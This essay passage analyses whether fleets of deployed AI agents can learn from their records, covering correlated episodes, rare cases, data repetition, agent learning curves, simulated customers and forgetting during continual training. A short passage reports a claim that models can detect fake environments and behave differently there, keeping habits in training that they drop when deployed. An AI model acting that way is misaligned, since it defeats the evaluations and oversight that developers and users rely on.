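The effective number of independent episodes can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between episodes. A correlation of 0.001 would be almost impossible to notice in any two episodes, but it limits any number of them to the equivalent of 1,000 independent ones. If a skill took 10,000 independent episodes to learn, a fleet whose episodes had that correlation would never learn it, however many copies it ran.

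In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) derived a formula of the same form for training. They compare the changes that two documents would make to a model's weights. In their account, documents with the same meaning change the weights in partly the same direction, and unrelated documents change them in unrelated directions. Suppose the training data contain K equally common meanings, and let s be the similarity between the changes from two documents that share a meaning. The average correlation is then s ÷ K, so the effective number of documents can't exceed K ÷ s.

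They measured s by altering 1,000 texts, for instance by translating them into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, how a text changed the weights depended mostly on surface features such as its language. In stronger models, a text and its translation changed the weights in increasingly similar ways, so the same log contains more repetition for a stronger model. As an illustration, with 1,000 kinds of task, raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 would lower the limit from 5,000 effective episodes to about 1,100.

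When some meanings are more common than others, K becomes 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, so popular tasks affect it heavily. The template with 81,196 copies makes up about 8 per cent of WildChat. If those copies are all alike, the entire log contains at most about 150 effective conversations, however varied the other 92 per cent are.

That effective number can't be right as a measure of what WildChat could teach, since a developer could delete all but one copy of the template and keep the rest. The formula is only a rough guide to learning because it was made for survey averages, which count every answer equally toward a single result, while a model has thousands of separate things to learn. Training also changes the model's weights less once it handles a case well, so more of the later changes come from cases it still gets wrong. The effective number is most useful as a warning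 against multiplying the value of one episode by the number of episodes.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The formula is better justified when many copies answer the same question and someone averages their answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion weights. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions, which asked for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten because the answers ranged over so many orders of magnitude.

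Errors by two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions. By the formula, 30 copies are equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent copies. Teams of 30 had a median error reduction of only 1.7 per cent compared with a single copy. If the copies had no shared bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

The copies answered separately, so they weren't influencing one another. On any one question, their answers scattered independently around the model's typical answer, which was often far from the truth. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. When copies discussed their answers over three rounds, the differences within a team shrank by 93 per cent, but the shared error stayed almost the same. Making the models' choices more random changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at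 most.

Using different models helps a little more. Errors by two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models count as 1.65 independent answers. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their verdicts were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more often when they are wrong if they are more accurate or come from the same developer, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

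Unlike the copies in these experiments, those in a deployed fleet mostly work on different tasks, and each customer's reaction is new information even if the agent's behaviour isn't. The correlation of 0.906 applies only to attempts at the same question. If a fleet worked on 1,000 equally common questions, and attempts at different questions were uncorrelated, the average correlation over all pairs of episodes would be about 0.0009.

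When copies of a model behave similarly, their records still don't show how well other approaches would have worked. If every copy answers a supplier's late delivery with a stern letter, then after 10,000 letters the developer knows precisely how suppliers respond to stern letters, but not whether a phone call would have worked better.

Variety is more valuable when there is feedback. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. An answer key would therefore have let a developer find a correct attempt to learn from on nearly every question, rather than train on the majority vote, including its mistakes.

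### Rare cases and the millionth consultant

Averages become precise long before a fleet has seen everything that can happen. If a case arises with probability p in each episode, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a case arises on average once in a million episodes, the chance of it appearing at least once is 0.1 per cent in a thousand episodes, 63 per cent in a million, and 95 per cent in three million.

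Collecting more episodes can make a rare case much more likely to appear while barely changing the effective number. With a correlation of 0.001, going from one million to ten million episodes raises the effective number only from 999 to just under 1,000, but it raises the chance of meeting a one-in-ten-million case from about 10 to 63 per cent. A developer can therefore stop early when measuring an agent's average performance, but has a reason to keep collecting when looking for its rarest failures, as Waymo does with unusual traffic.

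In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects diminishing returns from deployment. He thinks each of the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal, and each of the next 1,000 less. He doubts that consulting has a long enough tail of unusual situations for the millionth consultant to see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. One reply is that many jobs do have long tails, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would come across important things that no other copy had seen.

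Both positions depend on how many kinds of rare situation exist. Suppose consulting includes 100,000 of them, each arising once in a million tasks. Together they would make up a tenth of the work.

| Tasks done | Kinds seen at least once | Added by the latest million tasks | Chance that the next task shows a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 million | 63,200 | 63,200 | 3.7% |
| 2 million | 86,500 | 23,300 | 1.4% |
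| 3 million | 95,000 | 8,600 | 0.5% |

If each consultant did one task, the millionth would have a 3.7 per cent chance of seeing something new. But a consultant might do 200 tasks in a year, so a million consultants would do 200 million. Each of these situations would then turn up about 200 times, and the millionth consultant would almost certainly see nothing new unless even rarer situations existed.

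Real work probably has no sharp lower limit on how rare a situation can be. Suppose instead that the kth most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ kᵃ, a pattern that roughly fits how often words occur in a language. The number of different situations seen in n tasks then grows in proportion to n^(1 ÷ a). With a thousand times as many tasks, a model would see about 32 times as many different situations if a is 2, and more than 500 times as many if a is 1.1.

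Patel guesses that learning from deployment will follow a power law in the number of copies, which is what this pattern produces. He is right that later copies add little if a is 2, but the reply is right if a is close to 1. Neither side measures the exponent, which probably differs between jobs. The new situations also have to be worth learning from, since a consultant could keep meeting unfamiliar spreadsheet layouts without learning anything important.

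A million consultants together will see many things that a thousand would miss, even if the millionth alone is unlikely to see anything new. A developer would train on their combined experience, so asking only about the millionth consultant understates the case for volume.

By the running estimate, only about 1 per cent of chats and 8 per cent of programming tasks also leave a record that can teach the model something. A million chats have about a 63 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million case, but only about a 1 per cent chance of including a teachable record of it. To raise the second chance to 63 per cent, a developer would need roughly 100 million chats or 13 million programming tasks. If training needed 100 examples of the case, the developer would need about 100 times as many. A written warning that later copies can read, or a practice environment built around a single example,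 would need far fewer examples.

Companies have long hoped that more users would bring more data, which would improve the model and attract still more users. Patel observes that no company has gained a runaway lead this way. That fits diminishing returns from more data, but he also suggests that companies keep up by hiring one another's staff, trading rumours and reverse-engineering rivals' products. If so, the data could be valuable without giving any company a lasting advantage.

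### Training on the same data again

Training a model twice on the same record is the extreme case of repeating a situation without a new outcome. The results show that repetition is often useful, because a model rarely learns everything from a record in one pass.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models that had read new text. They define the value of a repeated token as

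(U* − U) ÷ (D − U)

where U is the amount of unique text, D is the total the model reads, and U* is the amount of new text that would have produced an equally good model. A value of 1 means that repeated text is as good as new text, and 0 means that it adds nothing.

A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. The value of later passes depended on how many training tokens the model received per weight. With 5 tokens per weight, the average value over eight passes was zero or less, while with 300 it was about 0.65, so eight passes were worth about five and a half passes of new text.

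The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after roughly

2.7 × (D ÷ N)^0.24 passes

where N is the number of weights. Llama 3 70B had about 214 training tokens per weight, which gives roughly ten passes. That extends the rule far beyond the models behind it, which had at most 361 million weights. With a fixed amount of text, larger models also tolerated fewer passes. The best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.

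Reuse makes a small set of good records more valuable to a developer. If the developer has permission to train on only a million sessions, it can train on them several times before it needs more. This reduces the number of sessions needed by perhaps a factor of five at most, which helps but is small compared with a sample-efficiency gap of 1,000.

Repetition does more harm when it is concentrated in part of the data, as it is in raw chat logs. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 10 per cent of the training tokens from a small pool of repeated documents. The largest model, with 344 million weights, did worst when each document in the pool appeared around 100 to 150 times. At that level of repetition, it performed no better than a model trained without repetition on 67 per cent of the computing power.

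An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. With few repeats, the pool is large and varied, and with thousands, it is small enough for the model to memorize using little of its capacity. In between, memorizing the pool takes up capacity that the model could have used to learn patterns that apply elsewhere. The most damaging number of repeats was lower for larger models, which suggests that even a moderately popular template could harm a frontier model. Removing duplicates can therefore prevent this damage as well as save computing time.

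Chai and Xiong likewise found that repeats did more harm when they were concentrated on fewer samples or when the model read the same portion several times in a row. Continuous training on a fleet's work could produce both patterns, for example if thousands of customers hit the same software fault on the same day.

Repeating examples can work better than adding new ones when training teaches a model to reason through problems at length. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates in every case and varied how many different worked solutions it saw. Training on 400 solutions 128 times each beat training on 51,200 solutions once each by 12 to 26 percentage points on maths and science tests.

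The model seems to have learned mainly how to finish its attempts. After one pass through the large set, only 24 per cent of them finished before running out of space, compared with 89 per cent after 32 passes through a smaller set. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the model was learning how to work through problems. The gains stopped once it had memorized its examples.

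A fleet's volume hardly matters for habits like this, because a developer needs only a few hundred suitable records and can ignore millions of others. Volume is more useful for knowledge that no small set of records contains, such as how thousands of different accounting programs fail.

Text from models may also be less varied than its volume suggests. Kazdan and colleagues compared documents in a large web corpus with their closest neighbours and found that near-repeats in meaning became much more common than expected once the corpus was large enough. In a corpus written by models, this happened at about a tenth of the size. By the earlier estimate, agents write around half of the new text in their own conversations, so their logs could also become repetitive at a smaller size.

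### How agents improve during one long task

A single agent's learning over many hours shows another form of diminishing returns. *EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance's Seed research group published in July, measures how agents improve when they can keep working on a task and receive feedback. It covers 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours of agent interaction.

| Kind of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 |
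| Software engineering | 36 |
| Optimization problems, such as scheduling | 19 |
| Professional work in finance, law, healthcare and education | 19 |
| Computer-checked mathematics | 13 |
| Games and simulators | 8 |

Agents get at least 12 hours for each task. Human experts needed 57 hours on average, and up to 320. The agent works in one isolated environment, where it can run its own tests. It submits its results to another, which holds the hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The software also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

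In the main experiment, five models each made three separate 12-hour attempts at every task. The scores run from 0 to 100 and record the best result so far.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

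Claude Opus 4.8 gained 39 points in its first two hours and 12.3 in the next ten. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's progress closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

where S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the score the curve eventually approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Late in a run, the remaining distance to S_max shrinks roughly as a power of time. If β were 1, each doubling of the time would halve it.

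The average R² is 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point. The same shape fitted longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

This precision applies only to averages. On a single task, an agent might make no progress for hours and then jump ahead. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps, which makes a close fit less remarkable. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

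To explain the curve's shape, the ByteDance group treats a task as a network of small parts, in which solving one part helps solve the parts connected to it. Progress is slow at first because few parts are solved, and slow at the end because few remain. If x is the share already solved, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). The group also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required, so progress depends on the logarithm of time. Together these assumptions produce the curve, but they are hard to test separately.

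Newer models learned faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, the gain over two hours rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, the gain doubled about every three months. More of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, though these models didn't always submit more often.

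Many attempts still brought little or no improvement. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest gain came after comments showed that one part of the analysis was limiting the total score, and the agent concentrated on that part.

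The comparison most relevant to a fleet tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, either in one continuous 12-hour run or in six separate two-hour runs. The agent kept its files and feedback throughout the continuous run and reached an average score of 43.0. The two-hour runs each started from nothing, and the best of them reached 36.1. The agent therefore learned something in the continuous run that six fresh starts didn't provide, which suggests that many short episodes may be a poor substitute for fewer long ones in a fleet if nothing carries over between them.

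*EdgeBench* measures learning within a run, not the pooling of lessons across copies of a model. The weights stayed fixed, and what an agent learned remained in its session and files. Testing pooling would require passing the lessons of one run to other copies, or training them into the weights, and then measuring whether those copies did better on tasks that none of them had tried.

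## Which skills offer enough trials

A fleet learns a skill sooner than a person only if enough copies practise it to make up for slow learning, unusable records, missing feedback and repetition. If each copy works at a person's pace,

fleet's learning time ÷ person's learning time = (gap × repetition factor) ÷ (copies × usable share × share with feedback)

This formula is the reciprocal of the earlier one for learning speed, with the share of tasks that teach something split into its parts. The repetition factor is the number of teachable tasks divided by their effective number, so at a factor of 11, eleven similar tasks teach as much as one independent task. The fleet matches the person when the result is 1.

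The next table adds the losses one at a time. All its values are illustrative.

| Assumption added | Calculation | Fleet's time relative to one person's |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1,000 and 10,000 copies | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 30% of records are usable | 0.1 ÷ 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 10% of those carry feedback | 0.33 ÷ 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Repetition factor of 11 | 3.3 × 11 | 37 |

If a person takes two years to learn the job, the fleet of 10,000 copies would take ten weeks on the first line and 73 years on the last. With a gap of 10 and every loss included, it would take about nine months.

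Running more copies could make up the shortfall, but the repetition factor would rise above 11 as additional copies increasingly met situations that other copies had already met. The fleet would therefore need more than the 367,000 or so copies that would match one learner at a factor of 11. How many more depends on how quickly new situations run out. The exponent a below is the one from the earlier discussion of rare cases.

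| How repetition grows | Copies needed to match one learner |
|---|---|
| It stays at 11 | 367,000 |
| New situations grow nearly as fast as tasks (a = 1.1) | 526,000 |
| New situations grow with the square root of tasks (a = 2) | 13 million |
| Every pair of tasks stays equally correlated | No number is enough |

On the last line, 10,000 copies produce 300 teachable tasks in each round of work, and a repetition factor of 11 implies an average correlation of 0.033 between those tasks. At that correlation, a round is equivalent to at most about 30 independent tasks, however many copies are working. With a gap of 1,000, the fleet would therefore need at least 33 times as long as a person. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a developer can discard repeats and look for unusual cases. Even so, 13 million copies in one job would be a large part of the tens to hundreds of millions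 of agents that Li and Bye expect new hardware to support.

### Five skills compared

The same numbers can be used to count trials, meaning single attempts with a result, instead of time. For every trial a person learns from, the fleet needs 1,000 × 11 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1), or about 367,000. The table applies this ratio to five skills. The number of trials a person needs is an assumption for each skill, and the other entries are rough judgements.

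| Skill | Trials available at once | Time until the result | Exact replay | Trials a person needs | Trials the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering support requests | Millions | Minutes to days | Only with simulated customers | 2,000 | 730 million |
| Fixing software bugs | Millions | Minutes with good tests, months for hidden faults | Yes | 1,000 | 370 million |
| Winning lawsuits | Thousands | Months to years | No | 50 | 18 million |
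| Founding a company | Thousands | Years | No | 2 | 730,000 |
| Fighting a war | Dozens at most | Months to years | No | 1 | 370,000 |

Fixing bugs can offer enough trials. OpenRouter's agents had an estimated 20 million conversations in one week, or about a billion a year at that rate, though these may be spread over many AI developers. Each developer can also replay a bug as often as it likes, so it needs fewer customers.

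Lawsuits take far too long to provide enough experience at this gap. A developer whose agents handled 10,000 cases at a time, each lasting two years, would need more than 3,600 years to collect 18 million cases. With a gap of 10, it would still need 37 years. The results are also hard to interpret because, as Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, nobody can repeat a case thousands of times with small changes to find out which of the model's actions won it.

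The figure for wars is absurd, which shows a weakness in counting trials this way. Most generals have fought few wars before they command one, and first-time founders have never started a company before. They must have learned most of what they know from sources such as history, exercises, earlier jobs and dealing with people. A model may also be able to apply what it learned elsewhere, and would then need far fewer trials of the rare activity itself.

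Rare activities also include common tasks. A lawsuit includes document searches and draft motions that a senior lawyer corrects the same day, and a war may include thousands of drone flights whose results are clear within minutes. A fleet of AI models could become very good at these tasks. It would get much less practice at deciding whether to settle a case or when to end a war, where the results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other events.

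Extra copies can't shorten the wait for a result. If a skill takes several rounds of correction, each building on the one before, then

shortest learning time = rounds × (time until the result + time to update the model)

Cursor completes a round for its programming agent in about five hours, so 20 rounds would take a little over four days. Twenty rounds of two-year lawsuits would take 40 years, no matter how many cases the fleet handled in each round. Feedback on programming may also become rarer, because Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer before a user checks on them. They also expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result rather than a single edit.

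### Practice in simulation

A developer that can't get enough real trials can try to simulate them, which is easiest for software. Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Grading is objective because the two programs' behavior can be compared, and there is already a great deal of software to copy. But thorough tests still take a lot of engineering work, and programmers are rarely asked for an exact copy. Barnett and colleagues, whose company builds such training environments, doubt that this training would make a model good at high-level management.

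In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes tell when an environment, such as a simulated computer, is fake, and behave differently in it. A model could then learn habits in training that it drops once deployed.

People are harder to simulate than computers, which limits simulated practice at handling support requests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks that normally use a simulated customer, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. Their 0-to-100 index covers how customers talk, share information, ask for clarification and react to mistakes, as well as how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it.

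Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little uncertainty, and changed course after an agent's mistake instead of objecting. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, so the problem may persist as models improve.

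Zhou and colleagues tested agents on simulated customers but didn't train any. An agent trained on patient customers who have their order numbers ready would get little practice with the calls that human staff find hardest. The benchmark's automatic score wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it checks whether the database ends up in the right state and has little relation to how people rated the service.

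*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents succeeded less often on hard tasks with simulated customers than with real people, and more often on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

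Simulation has worked better where the world follows fixed rules. *From Word to World* (2025) compared two sets of training data for Qwen2.5-7B, each containing 1,000 successful attempts at tasks. One set came from SciWorld, a text-based science environment, and the other from a language model that imitated it. The two sets worked equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone, although this also doubled the amount of data. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports a comparable result for web browsing, where an agent trained on simulated sessions matched one trained on a similar amount of data from real sessions.

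These results show that a model can simulate a small world well enough to train another model. But SciWorld is a computer program, so the "real" attempts were simulated too. No comparable experiment exists for a courtroom or a market, and it's hard to see how anyone would run one.

A fleet may do best with a mix of simulated and real trials. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) presents DreamGym, which trains an agent on simulated experience and can then continue training it in the real environment. DreamGym creates new versions of the tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, which are the most informative. A model could practice in simulation during the early stage of a skill, when nearly every attempt fails, and use the scarce real trials to learn what the simulation gets wrong.

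Patel describes a more ambitious version that he calls dreaming. After working with a customer, the model would use a lot of computing power to build practice environments based on that customer's work, then train in them. If this worked, one week of real work could provide many weeks of practice. Patel calls the idea speculative because simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

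### Whether deployment has to come first

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a model can't get good at most things without practising them, and that the data it would need doesn't exist for most skills. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI system that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its tests without getting much better at anything else.

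Reed considers programming an exception because the internet contains the work itself, in the form of code, while for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. As he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (an early round of investment in a company). He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write convincingly about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

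Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. First, a developer without access to the real task can't tell whether its model is improving. Even in programming, he reports, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

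Reed's strongest argument, about missing information, applies directly to founding a company or fighting a war. It shows that a model needs some real trials, but not how many. A human founder doesn't know in advance what customers want either, and may find out from a few dozen conversations. Reed replies that even an enormous improvement in sample efficiency is useless without relevant data, which is true of a model that is never deployed. But a deployed model that learned as quickly as a person would start producing that data on its first day at work, as a new employee does.

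Patel's position is close to Reed's, but he focuses more on the learner. He argues that real experience in most fields is scarce, ambiguous and different in every case. Much of it is also specific to one workplace, so other customers' sessions can't supply it. Running more copies of a model can't make up for that, so the model has to learn from little data. AI companies are betting that training on enough replayable tasks will produce a general problem-solver that can learn this way within a session. Patel calls it an open question whether such training would generalize from office tasks to building a business.

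That bet could be tested by checking whether models trained on more kinds of environment need fewer attempts to learn an unfamiliar task. If they do, the companies' approach is working, and models would need fewer lawsuits or start-ups to learn from. Dario Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel sees this as a discouraging hint, because if skills don't carry over even from short tasks to long ones, it is doubtful that they will carry over between tasks that differ more. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

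Forethought expects automated AI researchers to find a more sample-efficient algorithm first, and points out that developers have full access to AI research and can study every failure there. If the new algorithm cut the gap from 1,000 to 1, the fleet in the example would need only 367 copies to match one learner, even with every other loss unchanged. Fleet volume would then matter much less than having a few good records of each job.

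Reed objects that nobody could develop such an algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that trained networks transfer poorly to new tasks but learning algorithms transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method learned both games. The transformer, a network design made for text, also works for images and sound. People can learn string theory even though human learning evolved for hunting and gathering.

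Forethought also suggests developers could check for transfer by refining an algorithm on programming and maths, then seeing how quickly it learns an online game, specialized accounting software or an outdated government computer system. They could repeat this until they found a method that worked on everything they tried, whereas evolution never selected for transfer this deliberately.

This answers much of Reed's objection, but the examples are less reassuring about lawsuits and start-ups. Chess and Go have exact rules and can be replayed freely, and the transformer had enormous collections of images to learn from. People are the only clear example of learners that do well when results are slow, scarce and ambiguous, and their way of learning evolved in a world full of such results. If developers test an algorithm only on tasks with quick scores, it might depend on those scores without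 anyone noticing.

Patel doubts an earlier step of the plan. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He compares the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. A reader of Forethought's essay similarly argues that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field and may itself require learning from little data.

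Forethought agrees that early automated researchers would rely heavily on what people have written about current methods, and would understand their own inventions less well because no textbooks or tutorials about them existed. Having to produce that material themselves would slow them down. But they could make up for weak learning with speed, numbers and constant testing, and people could keep doing the parts of the work with the least data. The success rates of OpenAI's agents show that a system doesn't have to learn like a person to do useful research, but it is still unknown whether many short tasks add up to discovering a new way of learning.

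Reed and Forethought both think that AI systems would need real data to learn most jobs. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries they would automate most work within a year of the rapid phase of AI research, while Reed expects deployment to be slow and expensive. He considers the possibility that AI companies will build their own factories and record the workers, but thinks this would also take a long time. He also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley's point that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make records of today's work a poor guide to the work that is left.

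Reed and Patel have the better case about today's fleets. The sample-efficient algorithm doesn't exist yet, and without it a developer can't collect nearly enough attempts to train a model to win lawsuits. If Forethought is right about the order of events, that shortage will last only until the algorithm arrives.

### Putting the lessons into the weights

The break-even condition also assumes that the model can learn through training whatever is useful in the records. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it once, because training also involves calculating how each weight should change. If 3 per cent of tasks are worth training on, as in the example, one pass over them takes about 9 per cent of the computation needed to read all the tasks once. Testing each new version and generating extra attempts can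 take much more.

A more serious problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model can lose old skills while it learns new ones. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach from examples, trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with the same or better results on the new task. They attributed this to on-policy data, which comes from the model's own attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers a related rule that a model forgets more the further its behaviour on the new task moves from where it started.

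If on-policy data were essential, a developer would have to train on very recent records, since old ones come from an earlier version of the model. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this. They argue that much of the reported forgetting came from training settings that researchers had chosen only for the best result on the new task. They chose settings by the sum of two changes instead:

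score = gain on the new task + change on older tasks

In one test, researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools. Using fewer examples and making smaller weight changes at each step lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older tasks. Settings like these also let a model retain the science it had learned when it was then taught to use tools. Self-distillation, which is on-policy, tolerated a wider range of settings, but poor settings still caused heavy forgetting.

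This is good news for fleets, because it suggests that an easy adjustment prevents much of the damage. But Joshi and colleagues could balance old skills against new ones only because they tested the old ones, in nine categories from programming to refusing harmful requests. A model that does thousands of jobs could lose far more skills than any set of tests can cover. Small losses also accumulate. If each daily update removed 0.1 per cent of what remained of an untested skill, the model would lose 31 per cent of that skill in a year.

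Models may forget suddenly rather than gradually. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) describes models that learned a series of tasks involving images and text. With two common reinforcement learning methods, they forgot little during most early stages and then a lot during certain later ones. The advantage of reinforcement learning weakened when the new tasks differed sharply from the old. A developer could therefore make many safe updates before a harmful one.

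Another approach is to limit which weights can change. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a model that has many memory slots and updates only a few at a time during training. The model learned more new facts this way than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to existing models and also reports little forgetting. Both papers mainly test how well models learn facts, which is much simpler than learning to negotiate.

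A fleet that learned continually would go through hundreds of updates, each building on the last. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the hoped-for result as a virtuous cycle, in which a better model produces better records, which then produce a still better model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, found that repeated updates can also make a model worse. They had small Qwen3 models research questions on the web, turned the attempts into written lessons, and trained the models to act as if they had the lessons in front of them. They then repeated the process with the updated models. Existing methods helped in the first round, but performance collapsed in later rounds.

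Lessons about particular cases helped only briefly, and 94 per cent of them contained details specific to one question. Lessons that stated general principles helped for longer. After three rounds in which the teacher model received all the lessons at once, the trained model answered too early 64 per cent of the time, for instance without searching the web. It never answered too early when the teacher received only the lessons relevant to the current step.

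Chen and colleagues also found that over several rounds, training on complete attempts by the teacher was more stable than having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. They suggest that a teacher can make only local repairs to an attempt that has already gone wrong, whereas a complete attempt shows the student how to do the job properly. *Retaining by Doing* favours a model's own attempts, but it measured how much a model forgot, while Chen and colleagues measured whether it could keep improving round after round. A fleet would need a method that both limits forgetting and allows continued improvement. Neither study tested models close to the size of the leading ones.

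These problems help explain why developers still update models in separate, tested releases, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that the hard part of continual learning is automating it, because people have to watch training constantly and step in when it goes wrong. Cursor has automated much of this supervision for one product used mainly for one kind of work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a base model that changes every day after millions of sessions, and its training would have to be as reliable as Cursor's across every job users bring.

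A forum post, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, argues that for most practical purposes models don't need to change their weights, because long contexts and good memory systems are enough. The written rules in Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment support this for recurring tasks. Patel thinks notes can't convey every skill. He imagines a line of students new to the saxophone, each of whom tries it once and leaves notes for the next. However long the line, no student will play well on the first attempt.

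One advantage of notes over weights is that a new model can read them. Goedecke warns that a company whose model has learned on the job may lose those lessons when it switches to a better model. A developer faces the same problem with its whole fleet whenever it trains a new base model. It can train the new model on the old records, if it still has them, or have the old model teach the new one. A developer that deletes its records after 30 days would have to rely on the old model to pass on anything the fleet learned more than 30 days earlier.
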